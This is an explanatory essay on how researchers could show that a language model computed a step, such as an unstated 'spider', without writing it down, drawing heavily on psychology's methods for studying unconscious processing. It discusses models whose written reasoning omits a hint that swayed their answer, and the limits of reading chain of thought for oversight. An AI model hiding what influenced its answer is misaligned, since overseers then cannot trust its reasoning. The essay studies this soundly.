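# How to show that a language model computed something it never put into words

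## What does it mean to say that a model computed something it never stated?

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly producing a next word and adding it to the passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read that text to find out how the model reached its answer. But a model sometimes relies on a fact, a cue or a plan that it never writes down. It is hard to show that this has happened, and psychologists have faced the same difficulty since the nineteenth century in arguing about what people process without being aware of it.

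In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model completed it with "8". This is a two-hop question because answering it seems to require first identifying the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt (the text the user supplies) nor the output. A natural explanation is that the model worked out "spider" internally and then recalled how many legs a spider has.

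That claim is true only if the model computed the middle step and used it, but did not state it. Suppose the model's training text put webs and eight legs together so often that the model learned to go straight from one to the other. It would still answer "8" without mentioning spiders, but there would be no middle step to mention. If the model instead wrote "spiders spin webs, and spiders have eight legs" before answering, it may well have computed and used the step, but it also stated it.

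Showing that a model computed something it never stated requires evidence for both the computation and the omission. To show that the model computed it, researchers usually have to examine or alter the inside of the network, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the network and the answer changed to "6". To show that the model never stated it, they have to read what the model wrote. This is trivial for a one-character answer but harder for many pages of reasoning, where the model may have put the step in other words.

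### From one token to the next

Language models work on numbers rather than directly on words. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (2025) explains that an algorithm first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, and the model converts each token into a string of numbers. These numbers then go through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the results of the layer below, mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and passes the updated numbers to the next layer. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model), and those scores determine which token comes next.

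A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. Activations are the numbers the network computes during that pass. If the model did compute "spider", that step has to be somewhere in the activations.

The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process, so it can use its earlier output as notes. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out this way before its final answer. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this explicit reasoning in *Opening the Black Box* and contrast it with implicit reasoning, where the model combines several pieces of information within its activations and gives the answer without putting the intermediate steps into words.

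No model could write down everything it computes. A forward pass produces each token in a chain of thought, and the work of that pass comes before the token exists. If a model tried to explain how it chose a word, it would need further passes to choose the words of the explanation, and those passes would need explaining too. Much of the computation is also lost in the output, since a pass comprises billions of computations and ends in a single token (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*). So the fact that a model computes things it does not state is neither surprising nor worrying, and the claims worth arguing about are those that it computed a particular step without stating it.

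An unwritten chain of steps has a maximum length. Within a standard model, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A result formed in a high layer can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token and takes that token back in. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. Length is counted in elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and operations that can run in parallel count only once. Adding four numbers therefore counts as two operations, because the model can add both pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

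For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the largest model examined, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum text length, the bound is 11,662, compared with 4,490 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B. Doubling the text length adds only 20 operations to the 27B model's bound, so the bound depends almost entirely on the network's design. These figures are not counts of reasoning steps, because a single layer uses many elementary operations.

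Models can still do a lot under a fixed ceiling. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a closely related measure mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) roughly estimates that Astra, without writing any steps, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

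### Stated, sayable, used or merely present

"Not stated" covers several quite different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. Four statuses are worth keeping apart.

A step is *verbalised* if the model put it into the text it produced on that occasion. This includes the chain of thought, because the model wrote it and someone with access can read it. Companies often withhold much of that text from their customers, and people sometimes call the withheld text hidden reasoning too, but it still counts as verbalised.

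The word "spider" in the example is *verbalisable but unsaid*. Gurnee and colleagues call content "verbalizable" if the model is poised to speak about it if the occasion arises, whether or not it does so in a given case. To find such content, they built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, on average over many contexts. The list included "spider". In another test, they asked a model to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model wrote only the five numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

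Some information is *used but not in a verbalisable form*. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. The model broke its own lines at roughly the right column, which requires some record of how long a line is. Yet the lens showed no number anywhere in the prompt, and intervening on the number words did not move the line break. When they asked the model how long the line was, it answered "46", and the lens now showed number words at twenty positions. A computation therefore has to be classified separately on each occasion, because the same information can be unavailable for the model to state during one task and available in the next. The lens can detect only concepts that have a single-token name, and its inventors call it imperfect, so a missing number is weaker evidence than a number that is present.

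Finally, information can be *present but unused*. While a model continued a passage of Spanish prose, "Spanish" appeared in the lens, but the model kept writing fluent Spanish when "French" was swapped in. When the model was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the same swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model must have used something about Spanish to continue the passage, but it did not use this representation for that task. Baherwani and colleagues similarly warn that a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information off the activations, may succeed even when the model does not use that information.

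Hidden reasoning usually means something close to what Baherwani and colleagues call invisible reasoning, which is consequential computation inside a forward pass that leaves no interpretable trace in the output. "Consequential" rules out what is present but unused, and "no interpretable trace" rules out what the model verbalised. Both the unstated "spider" step and the tracking of a line's width fit this definition. The spider is the more typical example because a person would recognise it as a step and could have expected to see it on the page, whereas few would call keeping track of a line's width reasoning at all. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, similarly reserves the term for internal states that carry "intermediate task-relevant commitments" and excludes arbitrary activity in the network, but does not require the model to be able to put those states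 fully into words.

### Three cases, and two kinds of unawareness

Most claims of hidden reasoning in language models are about one of three things.

- **Omitted cues.** A prompt contains a hint, say a remark that a professor favours answer B, and the model switches to B while its written reasoning never mentions the remark.
- **Answers without written steps.** A model gives the right answer at once to a question that seems to need several steps, as with the spider, or with "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", which Claude Opus 4.5 completed directly with 49.
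- **Silent planning.** A model settles on something it will write later and shapes the words before it to fit, as when it has the rhyme "fight" ready before it begins the second line of a couplet.

Subliminal perception is the wrong comparison for the omitted cue, though it is the obvious one. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) gives recommendations that a group of 34 researchers with differing views of consciousness discussed and voted on. It defines unconscious processing as the effect of stimulus features that a person does not consciously perceive. A finding has to show that the person did not consciously perceive the stimulus and that the stimulus still had an effect. These two criteria match the two halves of the spider claim.

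In a typical experiment, a digit flashes between two masking images, too briefly to see. The participant then judges whether a second, clearly visible digit is larger or smaller than five. People respond more slowly when the first digit would have called for the opposite answer, even though they are unaware of the first digit itself.

Stockart and colleagues distinguish this from implicit processing, in which people perceive the stimulus but are unaware of its effect on them. For example, a shopper may hear the music in a shop without noticing that it influenced what they bought.

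An omitted cue is much more like the music than like the masked digit. The professor's remark is in the prompt, so the model processes it along with the rest of the text, and nothing in the set-up stops the model from repeating it if asked. The written reasoning leaves out the remark's influence on the answer. Testing whether the model can detect the remark, as one would test for a masked digit, would therefore prove little. It is more useful to check whether the model says that the remark affected its choice. Wang cites studies in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged such hints more often than other models did, though still far from always. The comparison with the music is limited, because the shopper fails to notice the effect, whereas a model's silence might have other causes, such as a habit of writing tidy explanations.

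The spider and the planned rhyme fit neither description very well, because the model produced them itself and nobody presented them to it. Psychologists have a category for this too. *Definitely maybe*, a 2017 commentary on unconscious processes, distinguishes the after-effects of subliminal perception from unconscious cognition in general. It holds that processing unperceived stimuli is only a part, perhaps a small part, of what minds do without awareness, and that both deserve study.

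A thought can be unverbalised without being unconscious. People leave most of their thoughts unsaid, including those they are fully aware of. Someone adding up a bill in their head, for example, knows the running total without telling anyone. Quanta Magazine reports that some neuroscientists think many forms of human thought do not need words. So even when a person doesn't state a thought, we can infer little about whether they were aware of it unless they had some occasion to state it.

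With models the inference is weaker still, because it is an open question whether they can be aware in the sense of having subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. They draw a comparison with access consciousness, a purely functional notion that covers the information a person can report, reason with and act on. In that sense, their finding about the unsaid "spider" suggests that the processing was not unconscious, because the model held the word in a form it could have reported.

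## How do psychologists argue that something was processed without awareness?

Psychologists usually compare two measures of how people respond to the same stimulus, one for processing and one for awareness. The indirect measure tests whether the stimulus affected what people did, without asking them about it. The direct measure tests whether they can report the stimulus or knowingly tell it apart from another.

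*Unconscious Perception* (Debner and Jacoby, 1994) recounts an 1884 experiment in which Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves, judging which of two slightly different pressures on a fingertip was heavier. They did better than chance even when they thought they were guessing. Psychologists have reported similar results ever since, but they disagree about whether such results show processing without awareness. Critics argue that people in these experiments are aware of more than the direct measure of awareness detects.

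### A digit shown for 29 milliseconds

The masked-digit experiment shows how the two measures work in practice. Lionel Naccache and Stanislas Dehaene ran several versions of it, including one with 36 people, reported in *Unconscious Masked Priming Depends on Temporal Attention* (Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene, 2002). The hidden digit, or prime, appears for 29 milliseconds between two masks of 71 milliseconds each, and the visible digit, or target, follows for 200 milliseconds. Participants press a right-hand button if the target is larger than 5 and a left-hand button if it is smaller, and nobody tells them about the prime.

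Primes and targets are the digits 1, 4, 6 and 9 in every combination. On half the trials, both digits are on the same side of 5 and correspond to the same button. On the other half, they correspond to opposite buttons. The indirect measure is the difference in response time between these two kinds of trial. In the first experiment, people answered about 19 milliseconds faster when the prime and target agreed, but only if they could predict when the target would appear. The effect disappeared when the timing was unpredictable, so processing without awareness can still depend on attention.

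For the direct measure, the same people then saw the same trials and judged whether the *prime* was larger or smaller than 5. Their accuracy did not differ reliably from the 50% expected from guessing, and none reported having seen a prime.

Both tasks depend on the same fact about the prime, as the argument requires. *Measuring unconscious cognition* (Schmidt, 2008) criticises an earlier version of the experiment, *Imaging unconscious semantic priming* (1998), because its direct tests didn't measure whether people knew if the prime was above or below 5, which is the information that speeds up or delays the response. People only had to detect whether a prime was present and to tell primes from random strings of letters.

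The indirect measure can also mislead, because after hundreds of trials the sight of a 9 might trigger the right-hand button by habit, without any comparison of numbers. This resembles the worry that a language model goes straight from webs to eight legs without computing "spider". Lecture slides from the Collège de France (2009) summarise a test by Naccache and Dehaene, who added the primes 2, 3, 7 and 8. These never appeared as visible targets, so nobody had practised a response to them. The familiar primes produced an effect of 22 milliseconds and the new ones an effect of 10 milliseconds. Habit cannot explain the effect of the new primes, though it may explain part of the larger effect of the familiar ones.

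### What a score of zero proves

Schmidt, in joint work with Dirk Vorberg, puts the inference into symbols. Let *c* be the information about the prime that is available for report and *u* the information that is not. Neither can be less than zero. The direct measure *D* and the indirect measure *I* may each depend on both:

D = D(c, u)  and  I = I(c, u)

The argument starts from the weak assumption that more information never lowers a measure. The sceptic's position, or null model, is that *u* contributes nothing and *c* alone produces both results. Evidence for processing without awareness has to contradict that model.

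In a simple dissociation, such as the one in the digit experiment, D = 0 and I > 0. This pattern alone does not show that anything was processed without awareness, because the direct test may be less sensitive to reportable information than the indirect measure is. Suppose that D stays at 0 until *c* reaches 1, while I always equals *c*. If *c* = 0.5 and *u* = 0, then D = 0 and I = 0.5, even though only reportable information affected the response.

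To exclude this possibility, one has to assume that the direct measure is exhaustive, meaning that *D* rises with every increase in *c*, however small. Then *D* = 0 implies *c* = 0, so *u* must have made *I* greater than zero. Schmidt compares an ordinary direct measure to an old barometer whose needle sticks until somebody taps the glass. An exhaustive measure would never stick. Random error in people's answers is enough to break the assumption, and much of the advice on designing awareness tests aims to make *D* respond to small changes in *c*.

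Testing several conditions helps somewhat. Schmidt finds it more convincing when *I* changes markedly across conditions while *D* stays constant than when *D* is zero in a single condition. The timing experiments nearly fit this pattern, because the priming effect appeared and disappeared while people's ability to judge the primes stayed near zero. A sceptic can still reply that attention changed the amount of *c* and that *D* was never sensitive enough to detect the change.

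Exhaustiveness is even harder to accept for a language model's written reasoning. If a model follows the professor's hint and never mentions it, *D* is zero and *I* is not. We can conclude that the model couldn't report the hint's influence only if we assume it writes down everything it could report, and the unsaid "spider" is evidence against that assumption.

*Using direct and indirect measures to study perception without awareness* (Reingold and Merikle, 1988) also examines a second assumption, exclusiveness, which is that the direct measure picks up *only* information available for report. A simple dissociation doesn't require exclusiveness, because an exhaustive measure that reads zero rules out *c* even if other things can affect the measure. Exclusiveness matters once *D* is above zero. Someone who classifies 60% of the primes correctly may have glimpsed some of them, or *u* may have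 made their guesses more accurate. A researcher who treats every correct answer as a sign of awareness will keep weakening the stimulus until *D* reaches zero, which may eliminate *u* as well.

Psychologists may report unconscious processing that didn't happen if their measure of awareness is not exhaustive, meaning it misses some of what a person is conscious of. If the measure is not exclusive, it also picks up unconscious influences, and they may overlook real unconscious processing. Timmermans and Cleeremans, in *How can we measure awareness?*, doubt that any measure can meet both requirements, because they think every task probably responds to conscious and unconscious influences together.

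Exclusiveness can also apply to the indirect measure. If *I* depended on *u* alone, any effect on it would show processing without awareness, and no direct test would be necessary. Schmidt proposes the start of a pointing movement as a candidate for such a measure. People pointed as fast as they could at a red or a green shape, just after coloured primes had flashed in the same places. When the primes' colours were swapped relative to the shapes, the finger started towards the wrong shape and then turned back. The earliest part of the movement depended only on the primes, regardless of which mask followed or how soon. Schmidt takes this to mean that the signal ran through the visual system in one direction, without feedback from later areas to earlier ones. If awareness requires such feedback, as several theories hold, the start of the movement reflects *u* alone. That assumption is far from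 certain, and Schmidt considers dissociations the safer method for now.

### Putting both measures on one scale

Reingold and Merikle proposed that psychologists give up looking for a perfect test of awareness and compare the sensitivity of the two measures instead. This requires a more modest assumption, that the direct measure is at least as sensitive to *c* as the indirect one. It is plausible because people in the direct task are trying to use whatever they know about the prime, whereas in the indirect task they have no reason to. If *I* nevertheless comes out larger than *D*, the reasoning runs

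I(c, u) > D(c, u) ≥ D(c, 0) ≥ I(c, 0)

and the two ends can differ only if *u* is greater than zero. Schmidt and Vorberg call this pattern a sensitivity dissociation. *D* need not be zero, nor does it have to be exclusive. Any contribution of *u* to the direct measure makes *D* larger and the pattern harder to obtain, so the error is on the cautious side.

The comparison makes sense only if both measures use the same unit, but the direct measure is a percentage of correct answers and the priming effect is in milliseconds. Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Number processing outside awareness?* with an example about babies. Newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than newborn girls on average, but the two ranges overlap almost completely, so guessing a baby's sex from its weight would be right only about 55% of the time. Yet weighing 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls would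 show a clear difference between the averages. The guesses correspond to a direct measure near chance and the difference in averages to a clear priming effect, even though both are based on the same information.

The shared unit is usually *d′* (d-prime), which measures how well a person or procedure tells two things apart, with zero meaning not at all. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Zerweck and colleagues apply it to response times by classifying each trial faster than that person's median as one where prime and target agreed, and each slower trial as one where prime and target disagreed. They then count how often this is right. If 54% of the agreeing trials and 46% of the disagreeing ones are faster than the median, d′ is 0.10 − (−0.10), or about 0.2. So a priming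 effect may be statistically beyond doubt even when response times distinguish the primes very poorly.

Zerweck and colleagues repeated the number task on these terms, with 18 people in the first experiment and 256 trials per person in each task. As in earlier studies, the primes clearly affected response times while direct judgments were close to chance. On the common scale, however, the indirect measure was no more sensitive than the direct one. Two further experiments, which varied the contrast and duration of the primes, had the same outcome, and the direct measure was more sensitive when the primes were easy to see. These results remove the sensitivity argument for unaware number processing in these experiments. They do not show that *u* was zero, because *u* could have contributed to both measures, and response times vary for many reasons unrelated to the prime.

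A newer study, *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2026), found that the indirect measure was more sensitive than the direct one in three of six participants when the mask followed the prime very quickly. The study used arrows instead of digits. Participants practised the direct task thoroughly and then completed at least 3,360 trials of each task, enough to analyse each person's data separately. All six showed similar priming effects but differed considerably in how well they could see the primes. As Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues point out, the conclusion still depends on Reingold and Merikle's assumption about the direct measure.

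### When one measure rises and the other falls

Schmidt and Vorberg's third pattern, the double dissociation, occurs when one manipulation moves *D* and *I* in opposite directions. It requires neither a score of zero nor a common scale.

Suppose an experimenter weakens the mask, and *D* rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while *I* falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If, as the sceptic holds, both depend on *c* alone and neither ever falls when *c* rises, then the rise in *D* means that *c* rose, and *I* should have risen or stayed at 0.6. It fell, so something other than *c* must have affected at least one of the measures. The argument depends only on the direction of the two changes, so it works even though one measure is in milliseconds and the other in percentages.

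| Dissociation | Pattern in the data | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | D = 0 while I > 0 | *D* detects any amount of *c*, however small |
| Sensitivity | I > D on a common scale | *D* is at least as sensitive to *c* as *I* is, and *u* never lowers *D* |
| Double | One manipulation moves *D* and *I* in opposite directions | Neither measure falls when *c* rises |

*D* has to change, so people must have some awareness of the prime in at least one condition. Schmidt concludes that an experiment can demonstrate unaware processing with stimuli that people partly see, which looks paradoxical at first. The proof also doesn't restrict how *u* affects the two measures, and it holds even if conscious and unconscious information suppress each other.

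Vorberg, Schmidt and colleagues obtained such data with arrows. Participants pressed a key for the direction of a large arrow, which also masked a smaller arrow shown just before it. The small arrow's effect on the response, called priming, grew with the delay between the two arrows. Under one set of timings, participants could not tell the small arrow's direction at all, in more than 3,000 trials each, which is a simple dissociation. Under another, their ability to tell its direction first fell as the delay grew and then recovered, while priming kept growing. *c* alone cannot explain both results over the range of delays where that ability fell and priming rose. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues repeated the experiment with the timings that had produced chance performance and found that awareness increased with the delay, as priming did. Their result weakens the evidence for the simple dissociation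 but does not affect the evidence for the double dissociation.

A reversal of the effect can serve the same purpose. Schmidt describes experiments by Philip Merikle and Steve Joordens in which the word "RED" or "GREEN" flashed before a row of coloured symbols, and people named the symbols' colour. Normally a matching word speeds up the response, but here most of the words mismatched, so somebody who saw "RED" could expect green. With a weak mask, people learned to use this and became faster on mismatching trials, while with a strong mask they stayed faster on matching ones. A measure that only ever rises with *c* could not reverse in this way as visibility improved.

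### Asking people not to use what they saw

All three dissociations use one task to measure awareness and another to measure processing in general. If every task draws on both conscious and unconscious processing, as Timmermans and Cleeremans suspect, it may be better to separate the two influences within a single task. Larry Jacoby's process-dissociation procedure does this by changing the instructions.

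In Debner and Jacoby's third experiment, a word such as "scalp" flashed for 100 milliseconds between two other words. Half a second after the last word, participants saw the beginning of a word, "sca__", and had to complete it. They were to use the flashed word if they could under *inclusion* instructions, and any other word under *exclusion* instructions. Those who had not seen a suitable word were to give the first completion that came to mind. In one condition, the flashed word appeared between two digits that participants had to add, which divided their attention.

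Let *C* be the probability that someone consciously perceives the word and *U* the probability that its unconscious influence, or plain luck, is enough to bring it to mind. (These are probabilities, whereas *c* and *u* were amounts of information.) With inclusion instructions both lead to the flashed word. With exclusion instructions people produce it only if it comes to mind and they did not consciously perceive it:

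inclusion = C + U(1 − C)
exclusion = U(1 − C)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *C*, and dividing exclusion by 1 − *C* gives *U*. With divided attention, people gave the flashed word on 71% of trials under inclusion and 60% under exclusion, so *C* = .71 − .60 = .11 and *U* = .60/.89, or about .67. Debner and Jacoby, who averaged over individual participants, report .68. People gave the target word 32% of the time when it had not been flashed, and subtracting this from *U* leaves about .36 for the effect of the flash.

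Part of this result is clear without the equations. People told to avoid the word produced it nearly twice as often as people who had never been shown it. Conscious perception should have made them produce it less often, as it did with full attention, when the rate under exclusion fell to 16%. An ordinary test would also have overestimated awareness. It would have subtracted the rate of lucky hits from the inclusion score (.71 − .32), suggesting that people saw 39% of the words, whereas the procedure estimates 11%. The rest were guesses influenced by the unseen word. Researchers have since given Claude the two instructions, and a failure to exclude would likewise suggest influence without control.

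The estimate of *U* depends on the stronger assumption that conscious and unconscious influences are independent. Multiplying *U* by 1 − C assumes that a word comes to mind unconsciously just as often when people consciously see it as when they do not. On that assumption, dividing attention reduced *C* from .75 to .11 but barely changed *U*, which went from .66 to .68. Other assumptions give different answers from the same data. If every word that people saw consciously also influenced them unconsciously, *U* would equal the inclusion score and would have fallen from .90 to .71. If the two influences never occurred together, *U* would equal the exclusion score and would have risen from .16 to .60.

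Debner and Jacoby acknowledge that it looks circular to use equations that presuppose independence as evidence for independence. They reply that they chose a manipulation that earlier memory research had led them to expect would affect one process but not the other. The prediction held in three experiments, with pairs of estimates for *U* of .75 and .76, .68 and .66, and .51 and .50. The equations do not guarantee this agreement, and the estimates of *U* can change. Showing the word for 50 milliseconds instead of 500 lowered both. The agreement is good evidence that the equations suit this task, but they would need to be tested again before being applied to another task or to a language model.

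### Could a single process explain the results?

Two tasks can dissociate even when the same process drives both, an objection that John Dunn and Kim Kirsner raised against dissociations in general in 1988. The proof above assumed that neither measure falls when *c* rises. Without that assumption, the toy data can be explained without *u*. If D = c and I = 0.7 − 0.5c, then raising *c* from 0.2 to 0.8 raises *D* from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers *I* from 0.6 to 0.3. This could happen in practice if people who notice a prime try to correct for its influence. Merikle and Joordens's reversal could be explained the same way, since it came from people using what they saw.

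Dunn and Kirsner's remedy is to look for a pattern they call reversed association, in which the two measures move in opposite directions across some conditions and together across others. If the toy data had a third condition with *D* = 0.9 and *I* = 0.7, the values of *I* from the lowest *D* to the highest would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. A single process cannot produce this pattern if each measure either always rises or always falls as that process gets stronger. The arrow experiment meets this stricter standard, because people's ability to identify the prime fell and then recovered while the priming effect kept growing.

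Exclusion scores also have a single-process explanation. Someone might see "scalp" too faintly to count it as seen, and it might still be the first word that comes to mind. Faint perception would then raise the exclusion score above chance, while clear perception would lower it below chance. Debner and Jacoby can answer that they define conscious perception by control, so a word people cannot keep out of their answers does not qualify. Under that definition their conclusion holds, but it only concerns what people can control, and people may still have dimly experienced the word.

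Some psychologists argue more generally that anyone who rejects the conscious-only account should first write down what it predicts. In one explicit version of that account, people must detect that something is there before they can identify it, and identify it before its meaning can affect them. A prime that nobody can detect should then have no effect through its meaning, and direct and indirect measures should rise and fall together. These psychologists think the evidence contradicts this model because the two measures moved in opposite directions in some experiments. They infer that conscious influences usually override unconscious ones, which have reliable effects only when people cannot even detect the stimulus.

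On that view, the direct test in the number task was too lenient. It showed that people could not tell whether the prime was above or below 5, but they might still have noticed that something had flashed. The 1998 version did include a detection test, which Schmidt considers a poor match for the priming effect. The two criticisms conflict because the tests have different purposes. A matched question checks whether people could report the information that affected their response, and a detection test checks whether they were aware of the stimulus at all.

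Schmidt also concedes to the critics that a dissociation can show that a single source of information does not explain the data, but cannot show that the second source is unconscious. People might have two kinds of conscious information, such as an impression of the arrow's shape and a sense of something flickering to the left, and the direct question might test only one of them. Similarly, a language model that fails to answer one question about a hint may be able to answer another.

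## When is a failure to report good evidence?

People can often do things they cannot explain. In a standard experiment on implicit learning, people memorise strings of letters such as MTTV and VXM. The strings look arbitrary, but the experimenter built them from an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows in which each arrow adds a letter. The experimenter then tells people that the strings followed rules, without saying what the rules were, and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules.

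Arthur Reber reported the first such experiment in 1967. His participants did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Reviews give different figures for their accuracy, 69% in *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) and 79% in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994). Yet the participants could not state the rules, and Reber concluded that they had learned them unconsciously.

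Everyone in this experiment can see the letters, so the experiment is more like the shop music than the masked digit. The question is whether people know what they have learned from the letters. Shanks and St. John reviewed three decades of such research and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily shown that people learn without awareness. They set two conditions for treating a failure to report as evidence. The *information criterion* requires the awareness test to probe the information that improved performance. The *sensitivity criterion* requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, which is the exhaustiveness assumption of the previous section.

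### What had people learned?

Reber's participants could not state the rules, but they may never have learned any. Someone who remembers which pairs of letters occurred during training can sort many new strings correctly without knowing the grammar.

Perruchet and Pacteau tested this idea in 1990. They trained people on whole strings, then asked them how familiar isolated pairs of letters were. People judged only three of the 25 pairs from training to be less familiar than any new pair. The researchers also made two sorts of faulty string. One sort contained a pair of letters that the grammar never produces, and the other contained only permitted pairs, but in a forbidden order. Anyone who knew the rules would reject both sorts, but someone who knew only pairs would tend to accept the second. On a scale where zero means random responding, people scored 22 at spotting the forbidden pairs and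 only 7 at spotting the forbidden orders.

This undermines Reber's conclusion, because people who learned only fragments had no rules to report, and they can report the fragments. But Altmann and colleagues trained people on letters and tested them on sequences of tones that followed the same grammar. Training improved their accuracy by about 5%, and remembering letter pairs could not have helped them with tones. Shanks and St. John make a reasonable guess that people had picked up a few simple regularities, such as that the first two symbols always differ, and could have reported them if asked.

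If a language model went directly from "webs" to "eight legs" without computing "spider" in between, it has no intermediate step to report, just as people who learned only fragments have no rules to report.

### Would a better question have found it?

In a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues, people pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. The trials came in sets of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its position on trial 7. Across 4,608 of these sets, people got faster at finding the seventh target, and they slowed down when the researchers changed the rules. None of them could describe a rule or even say which four trials mattered.

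The experiment fails the information criterion, because trial 6 alone was a useful clue. If the target appeared in quarter A on that trial, it was twice as likely to appear next in A or D as in B or C. Someone who had noticed this would respond faster, but Lewicki and colleagues counted people as aware only if they could give a complete sequence of positions.

It also fails the sensitivity criterion. While pressing buttons, people had the screen, the keyboard and the rhythm of the task to jog their memory, but they had none of these when they described the rules. Free recall is also a weak test in general. Nelson showed in 1978 that recognition tests detect memories that recall misses, but not the reverse. Some people may also have left out patterns they had half noticed because they thought the question was about complete rules.

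Shanks and St. John accept that performance in this experiment showed more knowledge than verbal reports did, but they deny that this shows unconscious learning, since the reports may have drawn on the same knowledge less efficiently. To rule that out, they recommend making the two tests as similar as possible, so that only the instructions differ.

Dienes, Broadbent and Berry found that people who had learned an artificial grammar could report knowledge that their written rules left out. People sorted strings with 63% accuracy, but when the researchers sorted the strings by the rules those people had written down, they got only 53% right. On its own, that gap would look like knowledge people could not report. The researchers also showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. This test was more sensitive than the sorting task, and people's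 answers to it predicted how they sorted the strings.

A model asked in a fresh conversation how it answered an earlier question no longer has the context in which it produced the answer. Its failure to mention a step is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't have reported that step at the time.

### Four requirements, and four studies that fell short

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, extended the two criteria to four: relevance, sensitivity, immediacy and reliability. Relevance is another name for the information criterion. As an example of a study that lacks it, they give a well-known experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they explained the choice by its quality and denied that position had affected it.

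Newell and Shanks think the shoppers may have been right that they chose by quality. Suppose they looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. Because the stockings were identical, they would always end up choosing the last pair. Position would affect the order of the comparisons, but the shoppers would still be deciding by quality. To show an unconscious influence, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to ask whether the shoppers had compared the pairs one after another.

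A model could respond to the professor's remark in a similar way. The remark might lead it to look harder for arguments for B, which it might then report accurately. Its explanation would be true of the last step but would omit the remark's influence, which is what a reader most needs to know. The relevance requirement is a reason not to call such an explanation false, but the omission still matters.

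The sensitivity requirement was a problem for research on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from several decks and gradually learn which ones pay. Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that people began to favor the better decks before they knew which ones were better. Maia and McClelland later asked a wider set of questions and found a good deal of knowledge that the original questions had missed.

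Immediacy means asking people during the behaviour or soon after it, before they forget. Baeyens and colleagues showed people neutral pictures, each followed by a picture they liked or disliked, and the neutral pictures took on some of that feeling. The effect was just as strong for pairs that people could not identify at the end of the session. Another group had to say during each pair what kind of picture they expected next. These people could report most of the pairs, and the few they could not report had no significant effect. But the questions also drew attention to the pairs. On a later recognition test, people seemed to be aware of 77% of the pairs, compared with 18% without the questions. An immediate test may therefore create the awareness it is supposed to measure, so Newell and Shanks recommend immediate tests only if they leave the behaviour unchanged.

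Newell and Shanks call an awareness test reliable if it is unaffected by factors that don't also affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter. A 2019 brain-imaging study by Sheikh and colleagues may not meet this criterion. They flashed words and found that brain activity differed between animate and inanimate words even when people said "I didn't see anything". But a cautious person may say that about a word they faintly saw, and caution changes what people say without changing how the brain responded to the word.

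### Not knowing that one knows

Dienes and Berry think an awareness test should measure what people believe about their own knowledge, not what they can get right, as this report has assumed so far. They use two thresholds that Cheesman and Merikle introduced in research on perception. Below the *objective threshold*, people perform at chance on a direct test. Below the *subjective threshold*, they may perform above chance but do not know that they know anything. Cheesman and Merikle found that stimuli could influence people below the subjective threshold but not below the objective one.

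Researchers can check in two ways whether knowledge falls below the subjective threshold. People satisfy the *guessing criterion* if they perform above chance when they say they are guessing. They satisfy the *zero-correlation criterion* if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. Someone might sort 80% of the strings correctly when they say they are sure and 60% when they say they are guessing. This person satisfies the guessing criterion but not the zero-correlation criterion, because they are more accurate when they are more confident. Someone who scores 65% in both cases satisfies both criteria.

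Both criteria concern people's knowledge of their own judgements, which they can have without knowing what the judgements are based on. A native speaker may be certain that a sentence is ungrammatical and have no idea why. A researcher using confidence ratings would class that judgement as conscious even though its basis is unconscious, which is a serious limitation for studying that basis.

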